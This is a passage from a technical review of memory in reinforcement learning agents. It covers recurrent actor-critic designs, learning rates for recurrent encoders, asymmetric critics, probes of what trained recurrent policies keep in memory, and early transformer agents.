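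Yang and Nguyen (2021), in *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control*, found a way to share that avoids both problems. They developed recurrent versions of DDPG, TD3 and SAC at the same time as Ni and colleagues were doing their work. Their recurrent SAC agent has five recurrent networks: one for the actor, one for each of two critics, and one for each critic's target network. In a version that needs less computation, the actor and both critics share one recurrent network, and the targets share a second. Only the critics' errors train the first shared network, because the program discards the part of the actor's gradient that would reach it. Yang and Nguyen reasoned that a critic needs a richer summary of the past than an actor, since it has to estimate the value of all actions and the actor only has to find the best one.

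The shared version learned about as well as the original and took much less time to train. It was less stable on one task, swinging up a pole on a cart with only velocities visible, and ended up better on another. It also made the two critics' estimates more alike, so taking the lower one gave less protection against overestimation. The estimates did rise, but this didn't visibly hurt the agent's performance.

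Sharing an encoder also works in some on-policy agents. OpenAI Five's actor and critic shared an LSTM, and the actor and critic in a public PPO program shared a GRU. Ni and colleagues compared this program, among others, with their own agent, which had separate encoders. On Ant with hidden velocities, the PPO program scored 2,103 and their agent scored about 350. PPO doesn't train the actor on gradients passed through the critic, so the second problem can't arise. The advice to use separate encoders is therefore best supported for off-policy agents in which both the actor's and the critic's losses would train the shared network.

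### Inputs, algorithm and context length

Ni and colleagues tested the other design choices by starting from the best variant on a benchmark and changing one choice at a time. For each change, the table shows the task where it made the largest difference. Higher numbers are better.

| Change | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past rewards added to the inputs | Walker, velocities hidden | 981.6 | 1,345.0 |
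| TD3 replaced by SAC | Ant, velocities hidden | 310.7 | 2,123.5 |
| LSTM replaced by GRU | Walker, varied physics, worst cases | 765.9 | 931.3 |
| Context length 64 raised to 400 | Cheetah, unknown target speed | −85.2 | −74.6 |
| Context length 64 cut to 5 | Hopper, unfamiliar physics (success rate) | 0.292 | 0.415 |
| Context length 64 cut to 5 | Walker, velocities only | 121.4 | 264.3 |

These are the most striking cases, and some are less certain than they look. The four runs behind the 765.9 had a standard deviation of 504, so the GRU's lead of 165 is weak evidence that it is better. Ni and colleagues found no significant difference between the two networks on average. Yang and Nguyen's LSTM and GRU agents also ended at similar levels, though they learned at different speeds, and both did far better than a plain recurrent network.

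The gain from past rewards is about as large as the standard deviation of the runs without them (339), but there is good reason to believe it. The Walker's reward depends on the robot's forward speed, which is one of the hidden quantities, and past rewards also improved results on other tasks with hidden velocities. On the tasks with varied physics, however, the best variants received only observations. Yang and Nguyen gave their agents the previous action whenever only velocities were visible, because this improved performance.

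The choice of algorithm made by far the largest difference. On Ant with hidden velocities, a recurrent network trained with SAC scored almost seven times as much as the same kind of network trained with TD3. Someone who tested only TD3 could easily have concluded that recurrent networks can't learn the task. But TD3 variants were best on four of the five kinds of task. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because most of the tasks have fairly simple dynamics, with Ant and Humanoid as the exceptions.

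Yang and Nguyen found SAC the most reliable. Their tasks included a pendulum and a pole on a cart, each with either positions or velocities hidden. Recurrent SAC did about as well on all of them, including the velocity-only pendulum, as a memoryless agent that saw the full state. Recurrent DDPG failed in two of five runs on the pendulum with hidden velocities and in every run when it had to swing up the pole on the cart. Recurrent TD3 did better but still had failed runs. Training pushes DDPG's actor toward actions that the critic overrates, and Yang and Nguyen suspect that this happens more under partial observability. TD3 and SAC both have safeguards against it.

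SAC's bonus for random behaviour may have helped as well. In a version of the water maze, where an agent has to find an invisible platform and return to it, only recurrent SAC learned consistently. But no algorithm reliably solved a task in which a robot finger must feel its way softly over two bumps to locate them, then stiffen and push the right-hand one. Some runs solved it in all three arrangements of the bumps, so the LSTM could represent the solution. The agent gets no reward until it happens to do all of this correctly, so the likely obstacle was exploration rather than memory.

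The results for context length are the hardest to interpret. Of the three lengths tested, 64 steps worked best on most benchmarks, but a longer context was better on some tasks and a shorter one on others. Ni and colleagues concluded that the right length depends on the task and recommended starting with a medium one. On the velocity-only Walker, shortening the context from 64 steps to five more than doubled the score and turned a loss to VRM into a win. This doesn't show that five steps of history are enough for the task, because the five-step agent scored only slightly higher than a memoryless SAC agent, which scored 214. The 64-step agent scored lower than the memoryless one. A later study showed that an agent can score far higher on this task than either the five-step or the 64-step agent did.

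### Small updates that grow along the sequence

In 2024, Luo, Tu and colleagues proposed a reason why recurrent agents have trouble with long sequences even when their gradients are stable, in *Efficient Recurrent Off-Policy RL Requires a Context-Encoder-Specific Learning Rate*. A weight update in a feedforward network affects each output once. In a recurrent network, the update also changes the hidden state, which feeds into the next step, where the changed weights are applied again, so the differences can accumulate.

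Let the recurrent network have weights $\theta$ before an update and $\theta'$ after it. At each step it computes a new hidden state and an output from the old hidden state and the current input:

$$h_t=F_\theta(h_{t-1},x_t),\qquad e_t=G_\theta(h_{t-1},x_t).$$

The derivation needs two assumptions. First, for the same hidden state and input, the update changes the next hidden state and the output by at most $\epsilon$ each. Second, if two hidden states differ by some distance, then after one step of the network the next hidden states differ by at most $K$ times that distance, with $K<1$, and the outputs differ by at most $K_e$ times that distance.

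Now run both versions of the network on the same inputs from the same starting state, and let $d_t=\lVert h_t-h'_t\rVert$. At each step the old difference shrinks by at least the factor $K$, and the changed weights add up to $\epsilon$:

$$d_t\le K\,d_{t-1}+\epsilon,\qquad d_0=0.$$

Applying this repeatedly gives $d_t\le\epsilon\,(1+K+\dots+K^{t-1})$, which is a geometric series. The output at step $t$ therefore changes by at most

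$$\lVert e_t-e'_t\rVert\le\epsilon\left(1+K_e\,\frac{1-K^{t-1}}{1-K}\right).$$

The bound is $\epsilon$ at the first step, then grows and levels off at $\epsilon\,(1+K_e/(1-K))$. With $K_e=1$, the bound as a multiple of $\epsilon$ is as follows.

| $K$ | Step 1 | Step 20 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 9.6 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 18.4 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 19.8 | 633 |

A network with a long memory needs $K$ close to 1, because otherwise old differences in its hidden state would fade. Forget gates near 1 therefore preserve the disturbance from each update, along with the signal and the gradient for learning to store it.

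Unlike an exploding gradient, this growth is bounded, and it is in how much the outputs change after an update, not in the size of the gradient. But the result is only an upper bound, and the second assumption is not guaranteed. Luo and colleagues write that the LSTM and the GRU satisfy $K<1$ because of their sigmoid gates. The gates limit the direct path from one memory cell to the next, but the other paths run through weight matrices, which can amplify differences between hidden states. A network that holds one bit by settling into one of two resting states violates the assumption, because it must push apart hidden states near the boundary between the two resting states.

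So the size of the effect has to be measured. Luo and colleagues took a trained policy for the velocity-only Walker and compared its actions on the same inputs before and after a single update. With a learning rate of 0.0003 for the recurrent part, the change in the action was five times as large at step 20 as at the first step. It levelled off after about 250 steps at roughly ten times its initial size. To change the actions this much by updating only the feedforward layers, they would have needed a learning rate of 0.006, which practitioners avoid because it makes training unstable.

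In supervised learning the targets stay fixed, so a network can recover from such a jump. An off-policy critic computes its targets partly from its own estimates, so when the estimates jump, the targets jump too, and the next update moves the critic toward the new targets. In two of the tasks, the critic's error stayed high with the ordinary learning rate and became extremely large late in training.

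The standard remedies, gradient clipping and truncated backpropagation, did not solve this. Without them, some runs ended early because the network produced infinite or undefined values. Clipping prevented these failures but did not improve the agent's rewards. Limiting backpropagation to 32 steps did not prevent all of them. Both methods restrain the gradient, but a modest change in the weights can still cause a large change in the outputs at the end of a long sequence.

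### A slower learning rate for the recurrent network

Luo and colleagues propose a lower learning rate for the recurrent encoder than for the rest of the agent. This reduces $\epsilon$ where the changes accumulate, without slowing learning in the feedforward layers. In most tasks they used 0.00001 for the encoder, 0.0003 for the actor's other layers and 0.001 for the critic's.

Their agent, RESeL, uses a variant of SAC with eight critic heads, and its actor and critic have separate encoders. It trains on whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. This was practical because they used Mamba, a linear recurrence that can process a sequence in parallel. An update took 17 milliseconds with Mamba and 66 with a GRU.

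The table gives average scores after 1.5 million steps. Luo and colleagues took the results for the other agents from earlier work.

| Task | RESeL | Recurrent agent of Ni and colleagues | PPO with a GRU | Memoryless SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, no velocities | 2,829 | 352 | 2,103 | 1,147 |
| Ant, velocities only | 1,971 | 1,137 | 690 | 651 |
| Cheetah, no velocities | 2,900 | 2,802 | 1,460 | 970 |
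| Cheetah, velocities only | 2,678 | 2,073 | 1,072 | 513 |
| Hopper, no velocities | 2,769 | 2,234 | 1,592 | 310 |
| Hopper, velocities only | 2,480 | 1,003 | 438 | 243 |
| Walker, no velocities | 2,244 | 940 | 651 | 483 |
| Walker, velocities only | 1,901 | 160 | 423 | 214 |

The last row changes how to read the earlier result on context length. On the velocity-only Walker, an agent trained on whole episodes scored about seven times as much as the five-step agent. When Luo and colleagues trained their own agent on 64-step pieces instead of whole episodes, it generally did worse, though the difference was smaller for Ant and Cheetah. A plausible reading is that Ni and colleagues found a short context better on this task because their training method did not work well with a longer one. Their agent also trained on pieces that each started from a zero hidden state, but when acting it had to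 carry its memory through the whole episode.

RESeL differs from the older agent in several ways, so the table alone doesn't show that the learning rate caused the improvement, but direct tests of the learning rate are more informative. With the other layers fixed at 0.0003, the velocity-only Walker agent did best when the encoder's rate was between 0.000005 and 0.00001. Using a single rate for the whole agent gave clearly lower scores at every value tested. Results were similar on the other seven tasks, except that a single rate was slightly better for Cheetah with hidden velocities. A rate that was too low did less harm than one that was too high. With a GRU in place of Mamba, the agent did about as well on three of four tasks, so the gains don't depend on the newer network.

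The method also worked beyond these robots. In one set of tasks, gravity varied between about 0.3 and 3.4 times its normal value, and the agent had to adapt to values not seen in training. RESeL averaged 5,945 on five robots, while ESCP, the best of the specialised methods, averaged 4,146. A recurrent SAC agent with an ordinary learning rate averaged 2,922, less than the 3,207 of SAC without memory. Comparing only those two SAC agents would suggest that memory is harmful here. RESeL also did better than variBAD on Ant-Dir, one of the tasks where the recurrent agent had lost in the earlier comparison.

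*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that a small learning rate for the recurrent encoder is also crucial for stable training in agents that learn from a fixed data set. In a bandit task, the learning rate was 0.000003 for the critic's encoder and 0.0001 for the layers above it.

However, some older agents succeeded despite their learning rates. Yang and Nguyen trained on whole episodes with a rate of 0.0003 throughout, and recurrent SAC learned nearly all their tasks. Those episodes lasted at most 200 steps, though, and the tasks were much simpler than controlling a walking robot. Luo and colleagues do not determine how the best rate for the encoder depends on the rate for the other layers, so for now the encoder's rate is another setting to tune.

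### What the critic should see

The puck-pushing arm, the robot hand and AlphaStar were each trained with a critic that received information the actor never had. Researchers call this an asymmetric actor-critic. The simplest version gives the critic only the environment's true state. This looks like an improvement, since the state determines what happens next and the critic no longer needs a memory.

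Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, showed that a critic that sees only the environment's state can mislead the actor. Future rewards also depend on the agent's later actions, and those depend on its history, which the state doesn't contain.

Suppose an agent must choose between two exits, one with a reward of 1 and the other −1. A nearby sign shows which exit is good, but the detour to read it reduces the total reward by 0.1. An agent that has read the sign can expect a reward of 1 at the exits, and an agent that hasn't can expect 0, so the detour raises the expected total reward by 0.9. The environment's state consists of the agent's position and the location of the good exit, so it doesn't include whether the agent has read the sign. If half the episodes include the detour, a critic given only the state learns the average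 value, 0.5, for an agent standing at the exits.

Suppose the actor learns from the critic's estimate at the exits, as in one-step bootstrapping. Both routes lead to the same estimate of 0.5, but the detour carries a penalty of 0.1, so the update teaches the agent to skip the sign. Although the critic has more information about the environment than the agent does, its estimate doesn't include the benefit of gathering information.

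The value 0.5 also depends on how often the agent has been reading the sign. More generally, Baisero and Amato prove that a value of the state alone is not well defined for an agent with memory. Computing it would require averaging over all the histories that could have led to the state, including histories of different lengths, and the problem defines no probability distribution over these. In practice the critic still learns something, but its target keeps changing with the latest data. For a memoryless agent the value is well defined under mild assumptions, but it is still generally biased.

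Their remedy is to give the critic both the history and the state. Averaged over the states the agent might be in, this critic's value equals the ordinary value of the history:

$$V^\pi(\tau_t)=\sum_s b_t(s)\,V^\pi(\tau_t,s),$$

where $b_t$ is the belief. At the exits, the critic now gives 1 to an agent that has read the sign and 0 to one that hasn't, so the detour gets its proper credit. The extra information doesn't teach the agent to act on something it can't see either. If the agent hasn't read the sign, going left looks good in half the episodes and bad in the other half, and the updates cancel out on average. In tasks that required agents to gather and remember information, Baisero and Amato found that this critic led to better policies, faster learning or both, compared with a critic that saw only the history or only the state. The critic for OpenAI's robot hand already had a similar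 form.

The harm from a state-only critic depends on how the actor uses it. The bias in the example comes from using the critic's estimate in place of later rewards. If the actor learns from the complete return and only subtracts the critic's value as a baseline, there is no bias, because the agent's choice depends on the state only through the history. PPO usually learns from a mix of actual rewards and the critic's estimates, so it should be less biased than an algorithm that relies on the next step's estimate.

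### Why the extra information speeds up learning

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, studied why seeing the state should help a critic, which the result that a critic is unbiased does not explain. They considered agents that act on a recursive summary of the past, as an LSTM policy does. Such a summary can encode two histories identically even though they imply different beliefs, which is called aliasing. A critic that reads only the summary must assign both histories the same value. When it bootstraps, it passes the resulting error back to earlier steps, as Lin had noticed with good and bad states that look alike.

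Lambrechts and colleagues derived bounds on the error of linear critics after a finite amount of training. The bound for the ordinary critic includes a term for aliasing. This term disappears when the critic also receives the state, because it can then tell the aliased situations apart.

The analysis assumes a fixed rule for updating the summary, while an LSTM learns its rule during training. Lambrechts and colleagues argue that the analysis is still informative, because aliasing can occur throughout training, especially at the start. Good feedback is most useful to an LSTM agent then, because its hidden state doesn't yet hold the right information. But a critic that depends on the same poor memory can't show what the agent should have stored. The extra information can also be used outside the critic. In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lambrechts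 trained models to predict it, which improved their summaries of the past and led to faster learning.

A critic with state and history normally needs its own recurrent network. In October 2026, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, proved that it can use the actor's hidden state instead. For any history the agent can encounter,

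$$V^\pi(s_t,h_t)=V^\pi(s_t,\tau_t).$$

The proof considers one time step. The next action depends on the history only through $h_t$. The next state depends on the current state $s_t$ and that action, and the next observation depends on the next state. The new hidden state depends on $h_t$, the action and the new observation. So $s_t$ and $h_t$ together determine the probabilities of everything that follows. This holds even when the actor's memory is poor, because anything it has forgotten can no longer affect its behaviour.

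Louette and colleagues let the critic read the actor's hidden state but block the critic's gradient there, so only the actor's objective trains the memory. Yang and Nguyen had done the reverse, letting only the critics train the shared network. Both designs keep the two gradients from conflicting.

Louette and colleagues tested the idea with PPO in a simulation of two small drones. The pursuer had a camera and a GRU, and had to come within 20 centimetres of the other drone within ten seconds. In one arena, a wall with a gap could hide the target. They trained each version 20 times. The critic that read the actor's memory learned faster than the one with its own recurrent network and did at least as well in the end. But it was only slightly better than the state-only critic, even in the arena with the wall. The bias that Baisero and Amato identified evidently did little harm here, perhaps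 because the pursuer is rewarded for keeping the target in view, which is also how it mostly gathers information.

The proof doesn't apply to a critic without access to the environment's state. Two histories can produce the same hidden state in the actor but different states in the environment, and then the actor's hidden state is not enough to predict the reward. If no simulator state is available, blocking the critic's gradient limits the critic to whatever information about the history the actor's hidden state retains.

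## From 2022: what trained recurrent policies keep in memory

An agent whose memory holds the belief can act optimally, but reinforcement learning only rewards good actions and doesn't directly train the agent to compute the belief. Researchers can check whether the hidden state comes to encode the belief anyway, at least in small tasks where they know the environment's probabilities and can compute or approximate the belief.

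### Hidden states compared with beliefs

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained deep recurrent Q-networks and tracked the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

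To estimate it, they trained a second network $F$ that gives a score to a hidden state $h$ paired with a belief $b$. In true pairs both come from the same moment of an episode, and in shuffled pairs they don't. For any $F$,

$$I(h;b)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\big[F(h,b)\big]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{F(h,b)}\big].$$

Training $F$ to maximize the right-hand side brings that side closer to the mutual information. The estimate rises as the scores better separate true pairs from shuffled ones.

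The tasks were T-mazes with corridors of length 50 and 100, a T-maze in which 30% of moves went in a random direction, and two versions of Mountain Hike. In Mountain Hike, the agent climbs towards a summit and observes only a noisy altitude. In the harder version, it also doesn't know which of four directions it is facing. The researchers compared five recurrent cells: the LSTM, the GRU, a minimal gated unit and two bistable cells, whose units can settle into either of two values. In the T-mazes, they biased exploratory moves towards the junction so that exploration would not be the main obstacle.

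Mutual information and return rose together during training, with linear correlations between 0.53 and 0.82 across the five tasks. Cells that reached higher returns generally had more information about the belief. The LSTM was among the weakest on both measures in several tasks, and the GRU also did poorly in the longer T-maze. In the ordinary T-mazes, no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum return.

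With a corridor of length 50, the agent can be in 51 places with the treasure on either of two sides, which makes 102 states, or 6.7 bits. Only one of these bits encodes which way to turn. The other 5.7 encode the agent's position, which a Q-network needs because values rise towards the junction. The best policy can do without it. A network could therefore have more than 5 bits of information about the belief without encoding which side the treasure is on.

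In another test, Lambrechts and colleagues gave the agent noisy observations of variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. As training went on, the hidden state held less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones, and this continued long after the policy had become optimal. But with four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, the network still held more bits about them than about the maze, because they contain much more information.

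A network can also predict reward well without holding the whole belief. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained GRUs to predict reward, rather than choose actions, in simulations of experiments with mice. In one task, a drink came 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after a smell in 90% of trials and never came in the other 10%. As time passes without a drink, the belief shifts towards none coming. A linear readout of 50 hidden units explained 41% of the variance in the belief before training, because even random recurrent connections retain traces of recent inputs, and 67% after training.

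Networks with only two hidden units also learned to predict the reward accurately, although the belief in this simulation had 25 numbers. A linear readout recovered much less of the belief from these networks. The timing of the activity distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably than the readout did. In every trained network, activity took longer to settle after a smell than after a drink, as the belief does. Untrained networks did not show this pattern.

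Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose that the memory can hold less than the full belief. In many control problems, the best action depends on the belief only through the gradient of the value, which is how much the expected future cost would change if the position or speed were slightly different. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, this gradient is a fixed matrix times the estimated state, so a network that tracks one can also track the other.

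PPO agents learned to stabilise a nonlinear oscillator while observing only one of its two variables. The optimal value gradients were computed separately, and a linear readout was fitted to predict them from the agents' hidden states. It explained 73% of the variance for the LSTM and 87% for the GRU. A linear readout from the true state also explained 87%, so there was no sign that either network held more information about the gradient than a good estimate of the state would provide. The LSTM may have lacked some of this information or stored it in a form that a linear readout can't extract.

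When Leeftink and colleagues added a training objective that pushed the actor's hidden state to encode the critic's value gradient, the figures rose to 93% and 95%. The same objective raised the returns of LSTM and GRU policies for two simulated humanoid robots. Training on reward alone evidently had not produced the most useful memory in these agents, although the extra objective may have helped in other ways, such as by giving the recurrent network a stronger training signal.

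### How the memory develops

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, a NeurIPS paper, studied almost the same problem as the robot on the rail. A mass moves along a line, and the network has to bring it to rest at zero while observing only its position. Let $p_t$ be the position, $v_t$ the speed and $u_t$ the force:

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+u_t .$$

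The experiments trained a plain recurrent network with 100 units on episodes of 50 steps. The theory used a linear network with a simplified recurrent matrix, so four numbers were enough to describe its behaviour. Learning went through three stages.

In the first stage, the recurrent connections contribute almost nothing, and the network applies a force proportional to the position, $u_t=\sigma p_t$. The motion then follows

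$$\begin{pmatrix}p_{t+1}\\v_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\\sigma&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p_t\\v_t\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{with eigenvalues }\lambda=1\pm\sqrt{\sigma}.$$

If $\sigma$ is positive, one eigenvalue is greater than 1, so the mass moves away from zero faster and faster. If $\sigma$ is negative, the eigenvalues are complex with absolute value $\sqrt{1+|\sigma|}$, so the mass swings back and forth in growing swings. No value of $\sigma$ brings the mass to rest, but a weak pull towards zero still helps in a short episode. Without any force, a mass that starts at zero with speed $v$ drifts to $50v$ in 50 steps. With $\sigma=-0.04$, it stays within about $13v$. Over 500 steps, however, the swings under the same policy would grow about 18,000-fold.

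In the second stage, the loss hardly fell. To stop the swings from growing, the force must also depend on the speed, which the network can infer only by combining the current position with earlier ones. According to the theory, this takes so long to learn because changes that improve control in the first few steps tend to make the long-run oscillation worse, so the two goals require nearly opposite changes to the weights. As the theory predicts, training from the same weights pushed the system towards instability when episodes were shorter and towards stability when they were longer. The plateau ended when the network and the mass together became stable. In the third stage, the network learned to bring the mass to rest quickly and without oscillating.

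Ger and Barak also trained an identical network to imitate an already trained one, using a fixed set of random inputs and the trained network's outputs for them, so its mistakes during training never affected its later inputs. At different points in training, they tested how well it controlled the mass. Its control at first improved about as much as that of the network trained in interaction, but then became much worse before it recovered. Over all of training, the imitation error fell about tenfold while the control error fell about ten-thousandfold. A small imitation error is therefore a poor guide to how well a recurrent policy will control something.

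A flat stretch in a recurrent agent's learning curve may therefore mean that the network is still learning to infer a missing quantity. The theory assumes direct gradients and a cost at every step, so it may not describe agents that learn from rare rewards. But it provides evidence, without any decoding, that the network uses its memory. A force proportional to the position can't stabilise the mass, so the trained network's success depends on what it retains from earlier steps.

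Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, tracked the memory of a plain recurrent network as it learned to balance a pendulum, observing the angle but not the velocity. They used a linear approximation of the network's update and calculated forgetting times from its eigenvalues, much as one can from an LSTM's forget gates. These times increased early in training and later decreased. Huang and colleagues call this "explore then compress", meaning that the network first gathers information over a long period and then keeps only what the task requires.

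The hidden states also came to form a ring, with neighbouring points corresponding to neighbouring angles. The network observed the angle at every step, so the ring may reflect only the current input rather than the kind of memory that would help in the velocity-only pendulum.

### Decoding compared with intervention

None of the studies that compared hidden states with beliefs, value gradients or angles changed the memory to see what happened. A readout can find information that the network never uses, as with the block size that researchers predicted from the robot hand's hidden state. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives an example from the language model OLMo-2-1B. A readout of the model's internal activity recovered the belief about a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state must be inferred from its outputs. But interventions on that activity failed entirely,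 even when the researchers replaced all of it at one point in the network.

A stronger test is to change the information in memory and predict how the agent's behaviour will change. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has a convolutional LSTM, whose memory cell holds a separate vector for each square of the board. The researchers used linear classifiers to read from this cell where the agent would walk and which way it would push each box.

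Each classifier has a vector of weights for every possible answer, such as "the agent will enter this square from the left". Bush and colleagues added these vectors to the memory cell to make the agent take a longer route than the one it preferred. This worked in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with 28 to 34% for random vectors of similar size. Changing the route of a box worked in 56 to 81% of cases, compared with 4 to 32% for random vectors. So the agent's actions depended on the plans in its memory. But a Sokoban player sees the whole board, so the agent uses this memory to work out a plan, not to infer an unobserved state.

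In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) intervened on LSTM policies in a task that hides the layout of the surroundings. A simulated robot had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house. It received its position and heading but had no camera or touch sensor, so it could detect a wall only when it tried to move and failed. It reached the goal in 95% of attempts. Its average path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means always taking the shortest path and failures count as zero.

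One experiment limited the trained agent's memory by recomputing its hidden state from zero at every step, using only the last $k$ observations. With $k=1$ the agent almost never reached the goal, and its performance improved until $k$ was about 1,000. The agent had not been trained to restart from zero in the middle of an episode, which could exaggerate the effect. But agents trained with a limit of 256 steps also did worse than the unrestricted agent, so the policy does use old observations.

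They also transplanted the first agent's memory into a second agent, which had to travel from the same start to the same goal. The second agent began with the hidden state the first agent had on arrival. It took shortcuts and left out detours, so its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. The transplanted memory accounts for only about 13 points of the 22-point difference, because a second agent that started with an empty memory scored roughly 72%. Memories from an untrained network were no better than empty ones. The transplant worked equally well when the second agent had to travel the route in reverse.

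The second agent had been trained with transplanted memories, so this experiment shows that the first agent's memory contained useful information about the layout, but not how that agent used it. The memory was also selective. When Wijmans and colleagues decoded the agent's past positions from its hidden state, their errors were larger for detours that looped back on themselves. This fits the finding that recurrent Q-networks lose information that is irrelevant to control. Maps of the house were easier to decode from trained than untrained memories, but they found no convincing maps in agents with a depth camera, perhaps because those agents need maps less.

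### Limit cycles

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (February 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues treat a trained agent and its environment as one system, whose state $(s_t,h_t)$ combines the environment's state with the network's hidden state. They report that this system settles into limit cycles, which are closed loops of states that it repeats and returns to after a small disturbance.

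They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, but no LSTMs, on small mazes and video games. As in RL², the agent played the same maze or level several times in a row and kept its hidden state when it returned to the start. After a few episodes it repeated the same route, and its hidden state followed a loop, ending an episode within about 0.00001 of where it had begun.

They tested whether the loop attracts nearby states by running two copies of the system with a tiny difference between them and measuring the separation $\delta_t$ at each step. The average of $\log(\delta_{t+1}/\delta_t)$ is negative if the copies come together. For example, a value of −0.1 means the gap shrinks by about 10% per step. The averages were mostly negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones.

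Some looping is expected in this set-up, because any network that gradually forgets its starting state will settle into a loop when it receives the same observations over and over. For example, suppose each step shrinks the difference between two hidden states to at most 90% of what it was, and the observations repeat every 50 steps. Each repetition then leaves at most about 0.5% of the difference, so all hidden states end up on the same loop.

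Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the loops could sustain themselves. They started a GRU from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the observations from one successful route. Most runs settled into loops that produced the wrong actions, which in a real maze would have led to different observations and broken the loop. Only a few groups of loops produced the actions that would lead to the observations being fed in, and untrained networks had no such groups.

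This result also shows how an agent can remember a maze even though small differences in its hidden state fade. The same observations led to different loops depending on the starting state, so the loop the network is in can store information, much as a single unit can store one bit by settling near one of two values.

They claim that limit cycles make recurrent policies more stable, because disturbances to the memory or the agent's position die out. The disturbances did die out in most of their tests, but recovery took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, probably because moving opponents keep the observations from repeating. They also suggest that this stability explains why recurrent policies generalise better than memoryless ones, but they compared their agents with untrained networks, not with memoryless policies.

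They argue that an agent can adapt by moving smoothly between neighbouring loops, because these correspond to similar routes. Using canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in two data sets that vary together, they found at least ten directions in which routes and loops had correlations above 0.7. In random hidden states constructed to produce the same actions, the correlations faded after about three directions. However, they didn't study how the hidden state moves towards a loop while the agent is still exploring, which is when adaptation takes place.

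To test whether the agent uses these matching directions, they took the hidden state of a GRU that had already found a good route through a maze, changed parts of it, and gave it to the agent at the start of a new attempt.

| Hidden state at the start | Typical number of steps until the agent settled on the best route |
|---|---|
| Zero | 250 |
| Copied from the solved maze | 50 |
| Copied, with everything except the matching directions randomised | 50 |
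| Copied, with only the matching directions randomised | 250 |

This is good evidence that the information about the route lies in the matching directions and that the agent acts on it. It is weaker evidence that limit cycles matter, because any memory of the route would save the agent from searching again, whether or not nearby hidden states return to a loop. Testing the cycles would require weakening the pull toward the loop while leaving the stored route intact, then checking whether the agent copes less well with disturbances or new mazes.

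## From 2019: transformers, linear recurrences and untrained memories as rivals

An LSTM must fit everything it may need later into a vector of fixed size, and training must find gates that keep the right information in it. Since 2019, researchers have tried three alternatives. A transformer keeps its past inputs and looks up the relevant ones. A linear recurrence still carries a fixed-size vector, but its update is simple enough for a computer to process many steps at once. A frozen recurrent network keeps its random recurrent weights fixed, and only the layers around it are trained.

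### Looking up the past

At each step, a transformer computes three vectors from its input: a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. It stores the keys and values of all steps and compares the current query with every stored key. In the form given by Irie, Yau and Gershman (2025), in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers*, the output is a weighted average of the values:

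$$\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{t,j}=\frac{e^{k_j^\top q_t}}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{k_i^\top q_t}}.$$

This operation is called attention. In a T-maze, the query at the junction should match the key from the first cell, so that the average consists mostly of the value that encodes the signal. If the match has a score of 5 and the other 1,499 steps have scores of 0, the signal gets only 9% of the weight. With a score of 10 it gets 94%, so the exponential allows a precise lookup even among many stored steps.

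In a transformer, the gradient also has a shorter path from the turn back to the signal. In an LSTM, it passes through every step in between, and with forget gates at 0.99, less than a millionth of it is left after 1,500 steps. Attention connects the two steps directly and scales the gradient by the attention weight. If all scores are equal at the start of training, that weight is 1/1,500, about 2,000 times the fraction left in the LSTM.

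However, the store grows with every step, and so does the number of comparisons per decision. Most transformers therefore have a maximum input length and discard older inputs. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so the network needs to be given their positions separately.

### A transformer that learns from rewards

Transformers had replaced LSTMs in much of language processing by 2019, but they did badly in reinforcement learning. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a standard 12-layer transformer on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks. It scored 5, compared with 99 for an LSTM, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a person scores 100.

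They made two changes. Each layer of a transformer adds the results of attention and of a small feedforward network to its input, and a standard transformer then rescales the sum. Parisotto and colleagues rescaled only what goes into attention and the feedforward network, which leaves a path from the first layer to the last with no rescaling on it. They also replaced each addition with a gate like the one in a GRU,

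$$g(x,y)=(1-z)\odot x+z\odot\tilde h,$$

where $x$ is the old content, $y$ is the new result, and $z$ and $\tilde h$ depend on both. A bias of 2 sets $z$ to about 0.12 at the start of training, so each gate passes on 88% of $x$ unchanged. In a network with four layers and eight gates, 36% of the input then gets through to the end, compared with 0.4% without the bias. In a test with a network of this size, the bias made learning much faster.

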